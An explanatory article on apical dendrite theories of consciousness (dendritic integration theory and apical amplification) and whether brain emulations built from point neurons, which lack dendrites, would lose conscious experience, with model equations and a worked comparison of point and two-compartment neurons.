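# Apical dendrite theories of consciousness and whether point-neuron brain emulations would lose experience

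## Pyramidal neurons, point neurons and brain emulation

Apical dendrite theories of consciousness tie conscious experience to the apical dendrite, the single long branch that rises from a pyramidal neuron towards the surface of the brain. Pyramidal neurons are the main excitatory cells of the cerebral cortex, and each also has short basal dendrites around its cell body, or soma. Dendritic integration theory (DIT), which Aru, Suzuki, Larkum and Bachmann proposed, holds that consciousness depends on signals passing from the top of the apical dendrite down to the soma. General anesthesia appears to block that passage. The related theory of apical amplification (AA) holds that conscious perception arises when input to the apical dendrite strengthens a neuron's response to its other input.

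The theories raise a difficulty for brain emulation, the proposed copying of a brain's workings in software. The most common large-scale brain models consist of point neurons, which have no dendrites. A point-neuron copy of a human brain might therefore behave like the original but experience nothing. It might still have experience if something in it performed the dendrites' function. Or perhaps no digital model would have experience, even one that included dendrites.

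### From layer 1 down to the soma

The cortex is a folded sheet of six layers, numbered from the surface inwards. Layer 5 pyramidal neurons are its main output cells. Their somas lie deep in the sheet, and the largest spread dendrites through nearly all of it. *Do psychic cells generate consciousness?* (Suzuki and Aru, 2025) lists their targets as nearby and distant cortex, the striatum, the brainstem, the spinal cord and the thalamus, a structure in the middle of the brain that exchanges signals with the whole cortex.

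The apical dendrite ends at the top of the cell, in layer 1, in thin branches called the apical tuft. Layer 1 contains no pyramidal somas and gets little local excitatory input, as Tang (2025) notes in the doctoral thesis *Top-down and bottom-up interactions for cortical bursting*. Most of the axons that end there come from higher cortical areas and from the higher-order thalamus, the thalamic nuclei that take their main input from the cortex and project back to it. Neuroscientists call this input feedback, or top-down input, and think that it carries context and expectation. According to Suzuki and Aru, the thalamic fibres end in the upper half of layer 1 and the cortical fibres in the lower half.

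Below the tuft, the branches join into a single trunk. A zone dense in calcium channels surrounds the trunk's main fork. Further down, thinner oblique dendrites leave the trunk, and below them is the soma, with the basal dendrites spreading from its base. *Anatomy and physiology of the thick-tufted layer 5 pyramidal neuron* (Ramaswamy and Markram, 2015) reports that most excitatory input lands on the basal dendrites, the oblique dendrites and the lower trunk. Much of it is feedforward input, which carries signals from the senses. Sensory fibres from the thalamus mostly reach layer 4 first, and local circuits then pass the signals to dendrites near the somas of layer 5 cells. Some thalamic fibres contact the oblique dendrites directly. For simplicity, modellers often group all input near the soma as basal input and all input to the tuft as apical input.

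This division is only a tendency. Tang points out that feedback axons also end in layers 5 and 6, and that in mice the feedback from secondary to primary visual cortex makes strong contact with dendrites near the soma. *A simplified morphological classification scheme for pyramidal cells in six layers* sorts the layer 5 pyramidal cells of young rats into four types. The two thick-tufted types reach the surface of the cortex, while the small-tufted and untufted types often stop in layer 4 or somewhat above it. Ramaswamy and Markram describe the Meynert cells of the visual cortex, which are among the biggest cells and are present in both humans and rodents. Their apical dendrites usually end without a thick tuft. The theories, and most of the models below, are about the thick-tufted cell.

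### Output spikes, dendritic spikes and bursts

The inside of a resting neuron is several tens of millivolts below its surroundings. Excitatory input raises this voltage. If the voltage near the soma gets high enough, the cell fires an output spike (an action potential), a pulse of about a millisecond that travels down the axon to other cells. The spike begins in the axon, about 35 micrometres from the soma. It also travels back into the dendrites, weakening as it goes.

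Ramaswamy and Markram report that in rats at least four weeks old, a voltage change in the apical tuft shrinks by almost 85 percent over the long distance to the soma. If the dendrite were a passive cable, feedback to layer 1 would hardly affect the cell's output. But the dendritic membrane contains channels that open when the voltage rises, and these can turn a strong input into a dendritic spike.

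The NMDA spike is named after the NMDA receptor, a channel that opens only when the transmitter glutamate has bound to it and the local voltage is already high enough to drive out a magnesium ion that blocks the pore. Several inputs that reach the same branch together can meet both conditions. According to *Local processors* (Hu, Glatz and Palmer, 2026), an NMDA spike lasts 50 to 100 milliseconds and stays local, spreading about 30 micrometres. Dendrites also produce local sodium spikes, which last only milliseconds.

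A single NMDA spike in the tuft does not reliably make the cell fire, but several on different branches can together set off a dendritic calcium spike in the channel-rich zone around the fork of the trunk. This much larger spike lasts tens to hundreds of milliseconds, spreads along the trunk, and holds the voltage at the soma high enough for the cell to fire a burst, a rapid group of output spikes. Two or more spikes within about ten milliseconds usually count as a burst, though criteria differ. Tang, for instance, required at least three spikes with gaps under 10 milliseconds.

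A calcium spike can also start with help from the soma. When basal input makes the cell fire, the output spike travels back up the trunk and adds its voltage to any apical input. *Modeling the calcium spike as a threshold triggered fixed waveform* summarises experiments by Larkum and colleagues in which the back-travelling spike and the apical input had to occur within 20 to 30 milliseconds of each other. With the best timing, the back-travelling spike halved the apical stimulus needed for a calcium spike. The resulting burst marks the coincidence of basal and apical input on which the theories base their account of consciousness.

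Suzuki and Aru define coupling as the degree to which activity in the dendrite propagates towards the soma. Coupling is high when apical activity reliably evokes output spikes, and the cell is decoupled when that activity dies out on the way. As Tang stresses, the physiological evidence for this comes almost entirely from slices of brain tissue. Slices lack an awake brain's constant synaptic input and its normal supply of neuromodulators, the chemicals that adjust how excitable cells are. Both can change how a dendrite combines its inputs.

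### The point neuron

A point neuron is a model with no spatial extent. The standard example is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. A textbook chapter, Neuronal Dynamics' *Introduction*, builds it from two ingredients: a linear equation for the voltage and a threshold for firing. *Integrate and Fire Model* (2023) derives the equation by treating the membrane as an electrical circuit. An input current $I(t)$ divides into a part that leaks out through a resistance $R$ and a part that charges a capacitance $C$:

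$$I(t) = \frac{U - U_{rest}}{R} + C\,\frac{dU}{dt}$$

Multiplying by $R$ and writing $\tau = RC$ gives the usual form:

$$\tau\,\frac{dU}{dt} = -(U - U_{rest}) + R\,I(t)$$

Here $U$ is the neuron's single voltage, and $U_{rest}$ is its resting value. Without input, $U$ decays back to rest with time constant $\tau$. When $U$ reaches the threshold, the model registers an output spike and resets $U$ to a lower value.

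A real layer 5 neuron has thousands of synapses at different places. In the point neuron all of them contribute to the single term $I(t)$. Divide the input into a basal and an apical part, and the voltage of a neuron that starts at rest is, until it fires:

$$U(t) = U_{rest} + \frac{1}{C}\int_0^t e^{-(t-s)/\tau}\,\big[\,I_{basal}(s) + I_{apical}(s)\,\big]\,ds$$

The basal and apical currents affect a point neuron's voltage only through their sum, so swapping their labels leaves the voltage unchanged. A modeller can give apical synapses a lower weight to imitate signal loss along the trunk, but the weighted current still enters the same sum.

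More elaborate point neurons add variables that make the cell fire less readily after repeated spikes or make it fire in bursts. Whether such a neuron bursts still depends on its total input and recent history, not on where the input arrived. Tracking apical input separately would require a second voltage or something equivalent, and the model would then no longer be a point neuron.

Point neurons take little computation to simulate, and software has been developed for them. Wybo, Ewert and colleagues (2026) report in *A NEST-based framework unlocks massively parallel simulation of networks of multi-compartment neurons* that existing tools are designed for either very detailed models or massive networks of point neurons, with little in between.

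### Two compartments and more

The smallest step beyond the point neuron is to give the apical dendrite a voltage of its own. A compartment is a stretch of neuron that the model treats as having one voltage. Pastorelli, Yegenoglu and colleagues (2025), in *Simplified two-compartment neuron with calcium dynamics capturing brain-state specific apical-amplification*, join a somatic compartment with voltage $V_s$ to an apical one with voltage $V_d$. With some terms gathered together, their two voltage equations are:

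$$C_s\frac{dV_s}{dt} = -g_s(V_s - E_s) + g_C(V_d - V_s) + I_s(t) + F_s$$

$$C_d\frac{dV_d}{dt} = -g_d(V_d - E_d) + g_C(V_s - V_d) + I_d(t) + I_{Ca} + I_{K} + B(t)$$

The first term in each line is the leak, as in the point neuron, where $g$ is the conductance (the inverse of resistance) and $E$ is the voltage towards which the leak pulls the compartment. Basal input enters as $I_s$ and apical input as $I_d$. The term $F_s$ stands for the currents that produce an output spike and make the next one harder to fire. In the apical line, $B(t)$ is a pulse that arrives shortly after each output spike and represents the spike travelling back up the trunk. The calcium current $I_{Ca}$ grows as $V_d$ rises and pushes $V_d$ higher still, and this feedback starts the calcium spike. Calcium then builds up inside the compartment and opens potassium channels, whose current $I_K$ ends the calcium spike.

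The coupling term $g_C(V_d - V_s)$ represents current flowing between the compartments, from the higher voltage to the lower. It has opposite signs in the two lines because current that leaves one compartment enters the other. The conductance $g_C$ roughly represents the apical trunk. If it is zero, apical input cannot reach the soma or affect the output. If it is very large, the two voltages become equal, and adding the two lines cancels the coupling terms and leaves one equation for one voltage, with $I_s$ and $I_d$ summed. The two kinds of input have distinct effects only between these extremes, when the trunk passes some current but not enough to equalize the voltages.

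Other two-compartment models use a rule to produce bursts instead of deriving them from ion currents. In *The role of gain neuromodulation in layer-5 pyramidal neurons* (2025), the soma switches from single spikes to bursts once the apical drive exceeds −30 millivolts. In *Field-theoretic approach to compartmental neuronal networks* (2025), each output spike triggers a calcium spike with a probability that depends on the dendrite's voltage, and each calcium spike causes a burst of fixed form.

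A detailed multicompartment neuron extends the scheme to the cell's whole shape. Wybo and colleagues give the general equation for compartment $i$:

$$C_i\frac{dV_i}{dt} = \sum_{j} g_{ij}(V_j - V_i) + g_i(E_i - V_i) + I_i^{channels} + I_i^{synapses}$$

The sum runs over the compartment's immediate neighbours. The conductances are symmetric, $g_{ij} = g_{ji}$, and the compartments form a tree without loops. Each compartment can have its own ion channels and synapses, so one tuft branch can produce an NMDA spike while the next does not. The two-compartment neuron cannot reproduce this because its whole tuft has one voltage.

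Modellers choose the length of the compartments from the electrotonic length constant $\lambda$, the distance over which a steady voltage falls to about 37 percent of its starting value in a long, uniform cable. For a dendrite of diameter $d$, with membrane resistance $R_m$ (for a unit of area) and internal resistivity $R_i$, it is:

$$\lambda = \sqrt{\frac{d\,R_m}{4\,R_i}}$$

A compartment must be short compared with $\lambda$ for it to be treated as having a single voltage. A tenth of $\lambda$ is a common choice. With a membrane resistance of 10,000 Ω·cm² and an internal resistivity of 100 Ω·cm, a dendrite one micrometre thick has a $\lambda$ of half a millimetre, so each compartment would be about 50 micrometres long. Ten millimetres of such dendrite would need about 200 compartments.

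### The same two inputs in both models

*Two-compartment neuronal spiking model expressing brain-state specific apical-amplification, -isolation and -drive regimes* (Pastorelli, Yegenoglu and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the model above, reports tests of the model neuron with short pulses of current. A basal pulse of 550 picoamperes, applied to the soma for 5 milliseconds, produced one output spike. An apical pulse with a peak of 950 picoamperes raised the soma's voltage by 11 millivolts but produced no spikes. When the apical pulse followed the basal one by 5 milliseconds, the neuron fired a burst of three spikes.

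The same inputs can be given to a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with, for illustration, a resistance of 125 megaohms, a time constant of 20 milliseconds and a threshold 15 millivolts above rest. Its voltage resets to rest after each spike. The basal pulse drives the voltage towards $550\ \text{pA} \times 125\ \text{M}\Omega \approx 69$ millivolts above rest. In 5 milliseconds the voltage would cover a fraction $1 - e^{-5/20} \approx 0.22$ of that distance, or 15.2 millivolts, so the neuron fires once, just before the pulse ends. The apical input is weighted to raise the voltage at the soma by 11 millivolts, as it does in the two-compartment neuron. It arrives just after the reset, so the voltage rises to about 11 millivolts above rest and then decays without a spike.

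| Input | Point neuron | Two-compartment neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Basal pulse alone | one spike | one spike |
| Apical pulse alone | no spike | no spike |
| Basal pulse, then apical pulse | one spike | burst of three |

In the two-compartment neuron, the output spike depolarizes the apical compartment, adding to the effect of the apical pulse. Together they raise $V_d$ into the range where the calcium current reinforces itself. While the calcium spike lasts, $V_d$ stays above $V_s$, and current flows through $g_C$ to the soma, which crosses its threshold again. Without the basal pulse, the neuron needed an apical pulse with a peak of at least 1,350 picoamperes to burst.

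Increasing the apical weight would not fix the point neuron. At full strength, a steady apical current of 950 picoamperes would bring it to threshold in under 3 milliseconds, so it would fire in response to apical input alone, which the two-compartment neuron does not do. The example shows what a second voltage makes possible, but it is not independent evidence about real cells, because Pastorelli and colleagues chose their parameters to reproduce what Larkum and colleagues had seen in slices. They used an evolutionary search that rewarded candidates for producing exactly three spikes in response to the paired pulses.

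### Emulation, simulation and grain

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, took the word emulation from computer science, where a program emulates another machine by reproducing its low-level functions. In their usage a simulation matches a system's outward results, while an emulation matches its internal causal dynamics at some suitable level of description. They also give a formal version. Let a system have a state $x$, which changes by a rule $f$ under inputs $I$, and outputs $O$ that depend on the state:

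$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

One system simulates another if, given the same inputs and a similar starting state, it produces the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the other if both also follow the same rule for changing state, once their states are matched one-to-one. Because brains are noisy and probably chaotic, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a looser standard for them, under which the copy may diverge from the original, but no further than noise could have shifted the original itself.

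*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps the distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but it would probably invent something plausible if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

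Both definitions depend on the level of detail chosen, or the grain of the emulation. The same network can be an emulation at a coarse grain and only a simulation at a finer one. If a network of point neurons reproduced which cells fire and when, through the same connections as in the brain, it would emulate the brain at the grain of whole neurons, although nothing in it would correspond to the voltage of an apical tuft. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of emulation, from abstract modules of information processing down to quantum interactions. Integrate-and-fire neurons belong to level 4 and compartment models to level 5, and a two-compartment neuron with a burst rule falls between them. In an informal poll at the Oxford workshop behind their report, the consensus was that whole brain emulation would need a level between 4 and 6, though two participants suspected that it might at first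 take level 8 or 9.

How much detail an emulation needs to reproduce the brain's activity depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, the existence of a level below which details can be left out. In a computer, the logic operations do not depend on the exact electric currents that carry them, so an emulator can ignore the currents. Turbulent fluids have no such separation, and predicting their large movements requires modeling the small ones. Nobody yet knows where this level lies in the brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues list the question of which biological details matter among the field's central open problems.

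### What losing experience would mean

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish several ways an emulation could succeed. It could succeed socially by filling a human role and, in the limiting case, giving answers that people who knew the original cannot tell from that person's. It could also have subjective mental states of the same kind as the original brain would have had. They leave open whether an emulation that succeeds socially would also have such mental states.

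An emulation would have lost experience if it achieved the social kind of success but had no subjective states. It would still describe the taste of coffee, complain of a headache and insist that it was conscious. A milder failure is also conceivable, in which the copy's experiences are fainter than the original's or different in kind.

The question assumes that the emulation behaves normally, which a point-neuron emulation might not. In the worked example, the two models gave different outputs to the same inputs. A copy that replaced every layer 5 cell with one point neuron would send single spikes where the brain sends bursts, and over billions of cells this could well change what the person does, perhaps in ways that anyone could observe. The harder case is an emulation that compensates for the missing dendrites, for example with extra units, and so keeps the behaviour.

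In that case, the emulation's own reports could not show whether it had experiences, because behaving normally includes making the same reports as the original person. Any reason to think experience was gone would have to come from a theory of what consciousness depends on in the brain, and from the evidence for that theory in humans and other animals.

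## How dendritic integration and apical amplification are said to produce consciousness

Scientists connected pyramidal neurons with the mind long before anyone could record from their dendrites. Suzuki and Aru recall that the neuroanatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal called these neurons psychic cells in 1899. In 1994 Francis Crick and Christof Koch suggested that the neurons that fire in step with awareness are the large layer 5 cells that fire in bursts and send their axons out of the cortex, though they admitted this was very simplistic. Neither suggestion included a mechanism, but recordings published in 1999 revealed a possible one.

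### Coincidence detection in single cells

Larkum, Zhu and Sakmann (1999), in *A new cellular mechanism for coupling inputs arriving at different cortical layers*, studied slices of the rat cortex that processes touch. They attached up to three electrodes to a single layer 5 pyramidal neuron, at the soma and along the apical dendrite, and injected brief currents shaped like those that synapses produce. In one cell, a pulse of 0.3 nanoamperes high up the dendrite raised the voltage at the soma by only 1.4 millivolts. A pulse at the soma alone made the cell fire once, and the spike travelled back up the dendrite without starting a calcium spike. But when the dendritic pulse followed the somatic one by 5 milliseconds, the two together started a calcium spike, and the cell fired a burst.

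The pairing worked in all 27 cells, producing bursts of two or three spikes at about 100 per second. It halved the dendritic threshold on average (49 percent), though the cell just described needed only 25 percent of the usual current. Larkum and colleagues named the effect BAC firing, for back-propagating action potential activated calcium spike firing.

The threshold was lowest when the dendritic pulse began 5 milliseconds after the somatic one, and it rose steeply at longer delays. At delays of about 10 to 130 milliseconds, the dendrite needed slightly more current than it would have without the earlier output spike. Later summaries give a wider window, such as 30 milliseconds in *Apical integration theory provides a neural basis for understanding disorganization and consciousness* (Silverstein, Zolnik and colleagues, 2026). The narrow window from 1999 applies to dendritic input that is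 only just strong enough to cause a burst, and bursts at other intervals needed more current.

A later study of rat cortex, *The Time Window for Generation of Dendritic Spikes*, found a similar effect in several layers. In thick-tufted layer 5 cells, a back-travelling spike lowered the average threshold for a dendritic spike by 43 percent, from 2,011 to 1,144 picoamperes. The reduction was 35 percent in layer 6 and 25 percent in layers 2 and 3. Coincidence detection therefore also occurs outside layer 5, though its effect was largest there.

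Inhibition can prevent the burst. In all five cell pairs that Larkum and colleagues tested, input from one inhibitory neighbour abolished the calcium spike and the burst but left the single output spike at the soma intact. Inhibition from several cells at once could block bursts for up to 400 milliseconds. When the team electrically stimulated fibres in layer 1 instead of injecting current into the dendrite, only 3 of 10 cells produced a full calcium spike. The others produced a weak one or none until drugs reduced the inhibition. So the mechanism works reliably with injected current, but with natural input it depends on the activity of local inhibitory cells.

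The 1999 paper suggests that bursts could bind together activity in different cortical regions, but it makes no claim about consciousness. In a 2013 review, Larkum presented the mechanism as an organizing principle for the whole cortex. *Apical Function in Neocortical Pyramidal Cells* (Phillips, Bachmann and Storm, 2018) reproduces recordings from that review in which apical input turned one output spike into a three-spike burst lasting 20 milliseconds. It adds that such bursts are rare in spontaneous activity, which makes them informative to the cells that receive them.

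### Dendritic integration theory, step by step

*Coupling the State and Contents of Consciousness* (Aru, Suzuki and colleagues, 2019) bases a theory on the position of layer 5 pyramidal neurons in the brain's wiring. Cortical areas exchange signals with one another through corticocortical loops and with the thalamus through thalamocortical loops. Layer 5 pyramidal neurons receive input from both kinds of loop and send output to both. *Dendritic integration theory* (Bachmann, Suzuki and Aru, 2020) connects this idea with decades of older work on the thalamus and proposes that the two kinds of loop interact inside single pyramidal cells.

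Suppose a person sees a dog. Signals from the eyes reach the basal dendrites of layer 5 cells in the visual cortex. Feedback from higher cortical areas and the higher-order thalamus reaches the apical tufts of the same cells, carrying context such as the sound of barking or the expectation of a dog at a familiar gate.

Activity in the tuft must then travel down the trunk to the soma. Silverstein and colleagues place the control point 200 to 400 micrometres from the soma, where the oblique dendrites branch off, and call it the coupling zone. When this zone is depolarized, tuft signals pass through it to the soma; otherwise they fade on the way.

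According to Suzuki and Aru, two types of receptor on the dendrite, metabotropic glutamate receptors and muscarinic acetylcholine receptors, largely determine whether the passage is open. A metabotropic receptor starts a chain of chemical reactions inside the cell and has no channel of its own. For one group of the glutamate receptors, these reactions release calcium from internal stores. Suzuki and Aru raise the possibility that this calcium regulates the coupling.

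Higher-order thalamus supplies some of the glutamate. A 2026 review, *The role of transthalamic pathways in perception*, reports that feedback pathways through the thalamus act mainly on metabotropic glutamate receptors, as the theory requires. The acetylcholine comes from the basal forebrain, which helps regulate arousal. ECN Berlin's *General Anesthesia Decouples Cortical Pyramidal Neurons*, a research centre's summary of experiments by Suzuki and Larkum, reports that blocking these receptors or inactivating the higher-order thalamus decoupled the cells just as anesthesia did.

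Once the passage is open, cells that receive both kinds of input fire bursts. Many of the thick-tufted cells send axons to the higher-order thalamus, whose fibres spread widely over the cortex, so a few bursting columns can influence distant areas. Aru and colleagues cite experiments in which layer 5 cells in the primary touch area activated the secondary touch area through the thalamus. When the experimenters chemically silenced the thalamic nucleus, the secondary area no longer responded. Thalamic fibres also return to the tufts of layer 5 cells, so the activity can sustain itself.

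In a decoupled brain, the basal dendrites still receive signals from the senses and the cells can still fire, but context no longer affects their output and the loop through the thalamus does not close. DIT holds that the remaining cortical processing is unconscious. Silverstein and colleagues summarize the central hypothesis as the claim that normal conscious perception in mammals requires apical dendrites across a population of layer 5 cells to close the thalamocortical loops. On this account, no single cell is conscious or indispensable.

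In this scheme, the thalamus opens the passage in these cells and also receives their output, so something else has to start the loop. Acetylcholine is one candidate. Silverstein and colleagues suggest another, layer 6b, a thin sheet of neurons at the bottom of the cortex. These neurons excite the tuft, the coupling zone and the higher-order thalamus, and respond strongly to orexin, a signalling molecule that promotes wakefulness.

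DIT's proponents have described the link between coupling and experience in more than one way. Larkum's talk abstract, *Dendritic Integration Theory*, describes pyramidal cells as gates that control how patterns of activity develop across the brain, and calls the flexible integration of data streams within cells the hallmark of conscious processing. Closer To Truth's *Dendritic Integration Theory* quotes a 2023 primer by Aru and others that allows for a stronger claim, that consciousness might be this integration itself. Another mechanism might be able to replace a gate, but if consciousness is the integration of two streams within a cell, a system without cells that do this could not be conscious.

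### Being conscious and being conscious of something

Researchers usually study the state of consciousness (awake, dreaming, anesthetized) separately from its contents (a dog, an itch), and have focused mainly on the thalamus for the state and the cortex for the contents. Aru and colleagues object that being conscious and having conscious contents always occur together, since nobody can taste coconut while unconscious and a healthy person who is conscious is always conscious of something.

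On this account, the state and the contents of consciousness depend on the same layer 5 cells. The state depends on whether the cells' apical dendrites are coupled to their cell bodies, and the contents depend on which coupled cells receive both sensory input and supporting feedback. When an awake person looks at a dog, the cells that respond to the dog's features receive both and fire in bursts. Under anesthesia, the eyes may still drive those cells, but feedback cannot amplify their response, so the person experiences neither the dog nor anything else.

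From this, Aru and colleagues predict that cortical processing is unconscious if it bypasses layer 5 pyramidal neurons or if apical input has too little effect on them. They use this prediction to explain why people see separate objects but never experience the computation that assigns an edge to one object and not to its neighbour. They explain in the same way why people don't experience how they choose and order words in speech. In their theory, the basal ganglia and the cerebellum, which help to control movement, lie outside the loop, and only their results can enter consciousness. The theory also gives no part of the cortex a special status, because an area's role in consciousness depends on how it interacts with the thalamus.

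Nobody knows whether the thalamus can open the passage in selected columns or only over the whole cortex at once. If it can only do the latter, thalamic gating accounts for the conscious state, and something else, presumably the pattern of feedback to the tufts, has to select its contents. The same cells would be involved in both, but through different processes.

Backward masking illustrates how DIT accounts for the contents of consciousness. In masking experiments, a briefly flashed target becomes invisible if a second image, the mask, appears in the same place 50 to 70 milliseconds later. According to DIT, the target starts the loop, but the cells are already responding to the mask by the time the thalamic signal reaches their apical dendrites, so the mask gets the amplification that the target triggered. In *Cellular psychology*, Phillips, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) derive from this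 the testable prediction that artificially activating the distal apical dendrites beforehand should weaken masking.

Without that test, masking is poor evidence for dendrites in particular. The explanation needs a slow signal that arrives late and boosts whatever activity is present, but the boost could take place anywhere in the cell. Older thalamocortical theories, including one Bachmann published in 1984, explained masking in much the same way without invoking calcium spikes.

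### Apical amplification

The psychologist William Phillips reached similar ideas through Coherent Infomax, a mathematical theory of the cortex that he developed with colleagues. In this theory, each local processor receives one set of inputs that determines what it signals and another that supplies context. The basal and apical inputs to a pyramidal cell later seemed to fit this division. In apical amplification, the context strengthens the cell's response to basal input when that input is relevant to activity elsewhere in the brain.

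Phillips and colleagues illustrated this in 2018 with an ambiguous symbol that people read as a letter between A and C but as a number between 12 and 14. The context determines how people read the symbol, but they can see the symbol without it, and context alone cannot make them see one. Phillips and colleagues suggest that context affects pyramidal cells in the same way, so that when the symbol appears among letters, context amplifies activity representing it as a letter and attenuates activity representing it as a number.

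On this view the apical input affects how strongly a cell transmits its message without becoming part of the message. *Cellular psychology* describes how researchers have measured this with partial information decomposition, a method for dividing up the information that an output carries about several inputs. In its usual form for two inputs, with output $Y$, basal input $B$ and apical input $A$, it is:

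$$I(Y; B, A) = U_B + U_A + R + S$$

The left side is the total information the output carries about the two inputs. $U_B$ is the part that only the basal input provides, $U_A$ the part that only the apical input provides, $R$ the part that either input alone would provide, and $S$ the part available only when both are known. In pure amplification, $U_A$ is close to zero.

It is not clear whether a bursting cell meets this condition. The idealized neuron stays silent without basal input, fires once with basal input alone and bursts with both basal and apical input. If each input is independently present half the time, the output carries one bit about the basal input, because any firing reveals it. The output also carries half a bit about the apical input, because a burst means that apical input was present and a single spike means that it was absent. How much of that half bit belongs in $U_A$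 depends on the rule for dividing the total, and researchers have proposed several rules that give different answers. The separation between message and volume is more accurate if receiving cells respond only to the strength of the signal than if they can tell bursts from single spikes.

In *Apical amplification* (2021), Marvan, Polák and colleagues turned the idea into a theory of conscious perception. They start from the finding that stimuli people fail to see still activate the sensory areas that handle visible ones, but more weakly. This difference can arise without any change in the stimulus. In binocular rivalry, where each eye receives a different picture, an unchanging image drops in and out of awareness. Marvan and colleagues infer that the brain first processes contents unconsciously, and that amplification then makes some of them conscious. They propose that apical input provides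 this amplification.

The inference supports amplification of some kind. It gives less support to the claim that amplification happens in the apical dendrite, because brain scans and scalp recordings cannot distinguish an apical effect from, say, stronger firing in the cells that provide the basal input. The theory also needs a threshold of amplification below which a content stays unconscious, and nobody has measured it. However, Marvan and colleagues cite findings that too much attentional amplification can extinguish awareness of a stimulus.

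Bachmann helped write the founding papers of both theories, and Marvan and colleagues call AA and DIT complementary, though they list several differences. The term "integration" in DIT suggests that the two streams merge, whereas in AA they stay separate. DIT also holds that the contents of the two streams should match, while AA requires only that both inputs excite the cell at the same time. Marvan and colleagues doubt that the contents could match, because the tuft sums signals from sources as different as the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, and the prefrontal cortex. The resulting single voltage cannot convey what each source contributed.

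AA also puts more weight on perception than on the overall state. Marvan and colleagues hold that arousal sets the conditions for amplification but is not enough for awareness. They stress noradrenaline, a neuromodulator that rises with alertness. The apical tuft contains many HCN channels, whose current weakens apical signals before they can add up. Noradrenaline reduces this current, making calcium spikes easier to trigger. The same feedback can therefore have a larger effect when an awake person becomes more alert.

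### Apical isolation and apical drive

Amplification is meant to describe normal waking perception. For other states, Phillips and colleagues define two more ways a pyramidal cell can operate. In apical isolation, input to the tuft doesn't change the cell's firing, although it can still strengthen or weaken some synapses. In apical drive, input to the tuft makes the cell fire without help from basal input. The table shows their proposal, which *Cellular psychology* describes as putative.

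| Regime | Proposed state | Acetylcholine | Noradrenaline | Conscious experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apical amplification | waking perception | moderate to high | moderate to high | yes |
| Apical isolation | deep (slow-wave) sleep | low to minimal | low to minimal | no |
| Apical drive | dreaming in REM sleep | maximal | minimal | partly |
| Apical drive | waking thought and imagery | high to maximal | high to maximal | yes |

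Isolation is another name for decoupling, and it lets the theory treat deep sleep much like anesthesia. In drive, feedback alone activates the cells that a real dog would have activated, which explains how a sleeper can see a dog without any signal about one from the eyes. Phillips and colleagues extend this explanation to hallucinations and to the mice in the whisker experiments, which, after experimenters stimulated their apical dendrites, reported touches that had not occurred.

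The evidence for this scheme is uneven. Models of layer 5 cells have produced four modes of operation resembling those in the table, which shows that one type of cell could behave in all these ways, but not that cells in a dreaming brain do. Marvan and colleagues are also inconsistent, attributing dreams to apical drive in one passage but writing in another that apical input has little or no effect in either REM or slow-wave sleep.

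If dreams are experiences and occur under apical drive, with little basal input, then experience does not require signals from the senses to match feedback. The theories would require more generally that activity in the apical dendrite reach the soma and change the cell's output, in both waking perception and dreaming. Coincidence detection would be the form this requirement takes during waking perception.

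### The earlier theory of LaBerge and Kasevich

David LaBerge and Ray Kasevich published an apical dendrite theory of consciousness in 2007. Closer To Truth describes it as a substantially different predecessor of DIT. Their basic unit was the minicolumn, a narrow vertical group of cortical neurons, which they divided into two circuits. The shell circuit identifies and categorizes sensory information and handles most input and output. The axis circuit, built around the apical dendrites, sustains the sensory impression. They proposed that an impression becomes conscious when activity in the axis circuit is strong and stable and lasts long enough.

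DIT and AA require apical activity to change what the cell sends to other cells. For LaBerge and Kasevich, the sustained activity in the dendrite mattered in its own right. They proposed that the conscious aspect of an impression might correspond to the relatively intense electromagnetic field in and immediately around an active apical dendrite. This was the more speculative part of their theory, and the later theories did not adopt it. Marvan and colleagues count LaBerge's work among several related proposals and note that he emphasized brain rhythms, while they emphasize arousal.

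### How the mechanism is meant to fit other theories

Most prominent theories of consciousness concern networks, and proponents of DIT and AA present their mechanism as one that those networks could use. Recurrent processing theory holds that perception becomes conscious when higher sensory areas send signals back to lower ones. Many of these returning signals end on apical dendrites. Marvan and colleagues add that a loop would risk runaway excitation if every stage could drive the next by itself, and that the risk is smaller if returning signals can only amplify input a cell already receives from elsewhere. On their account, recurrence contributes to consciousness because it triggers amplification inside cells, not merely because signals travel in a loop.

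Global neuronal workspace theory holds that content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, after a sudden spread of activity called ignition. Suzuki and Aru suggest that coupling could control ignition. *The role of transthalamic pathways in perception* instead suggests that strong forward pathways through the thalamus might trigger ignition, while feedback pathways regulate coupling. Marvan and colleagues argue that amplification explains how cells can receive the broadcast without changing what they signal. A cell that responds to vertical edges could receive the broadcast at its tuft and still signal vertical edges, only more or less strongly.

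Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the set of elements that has the most irreducible causal power over itself. Suzuki and Aru propose that coupling controls how far the thalamocortical system is integrated, and they cite modelling in which impaired dendritic integration sharply reduced the system's repertoire of causes and effects. Marvan and colleagues think the theory fits less closely with apical amplification, because in apical amplification the context does not merge with the sensory signal. The two accounts also differ on location, since integrated information theorists mostly place visual experience in the back of the cortex, while apical amplification requires contextual input that comes partly from outside that region.

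The fit with predictive coding is worse. In the best-known versions of that theory, higher areas send down predictions that inhibit the activity they explain. Phillips and colleagues object in *Cellular psychology* that the tuft sends the soma only excitatory signals. They think the two approaches can be reconciled, since a brain that gets better at predicting also makes fewer errors, but they do not say that anyone has reconciled them.

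Apical amplification is compatible with many rival network theories, which disagree about where and why consciousness arises, so it cannot show which of them is right. This compatibility also leaves open how important the dendrite is. If coupling matters only because it lets the workspace ignite, then consciousness depends on ignition, and coupling is just how mammalian brains produce ignition. Marvan and colleagues lean towards this view. They do not assume that experience occurs in single cells, and they regard amplification as a necessary mechanism for the network activity that makes up human perceptual experience.

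### What the theories' authors concede

Suzuki and Aru acknowledge evidence that consciousness may not need the cortex. Cats and rats behaved, with minor exceptions, like intact animals after experimenters removed their cortex. People with epilepsy have remained conscious after surgeons removed large parts of theirs. The human cases are less of a problem for DIT than the animal ones, because the patients kept many layer 5 cells and the theory gives no single area a special role. But if an animal with no cortex has experiences, those experiences cannot depend on layer 5 pyramidal neurons.

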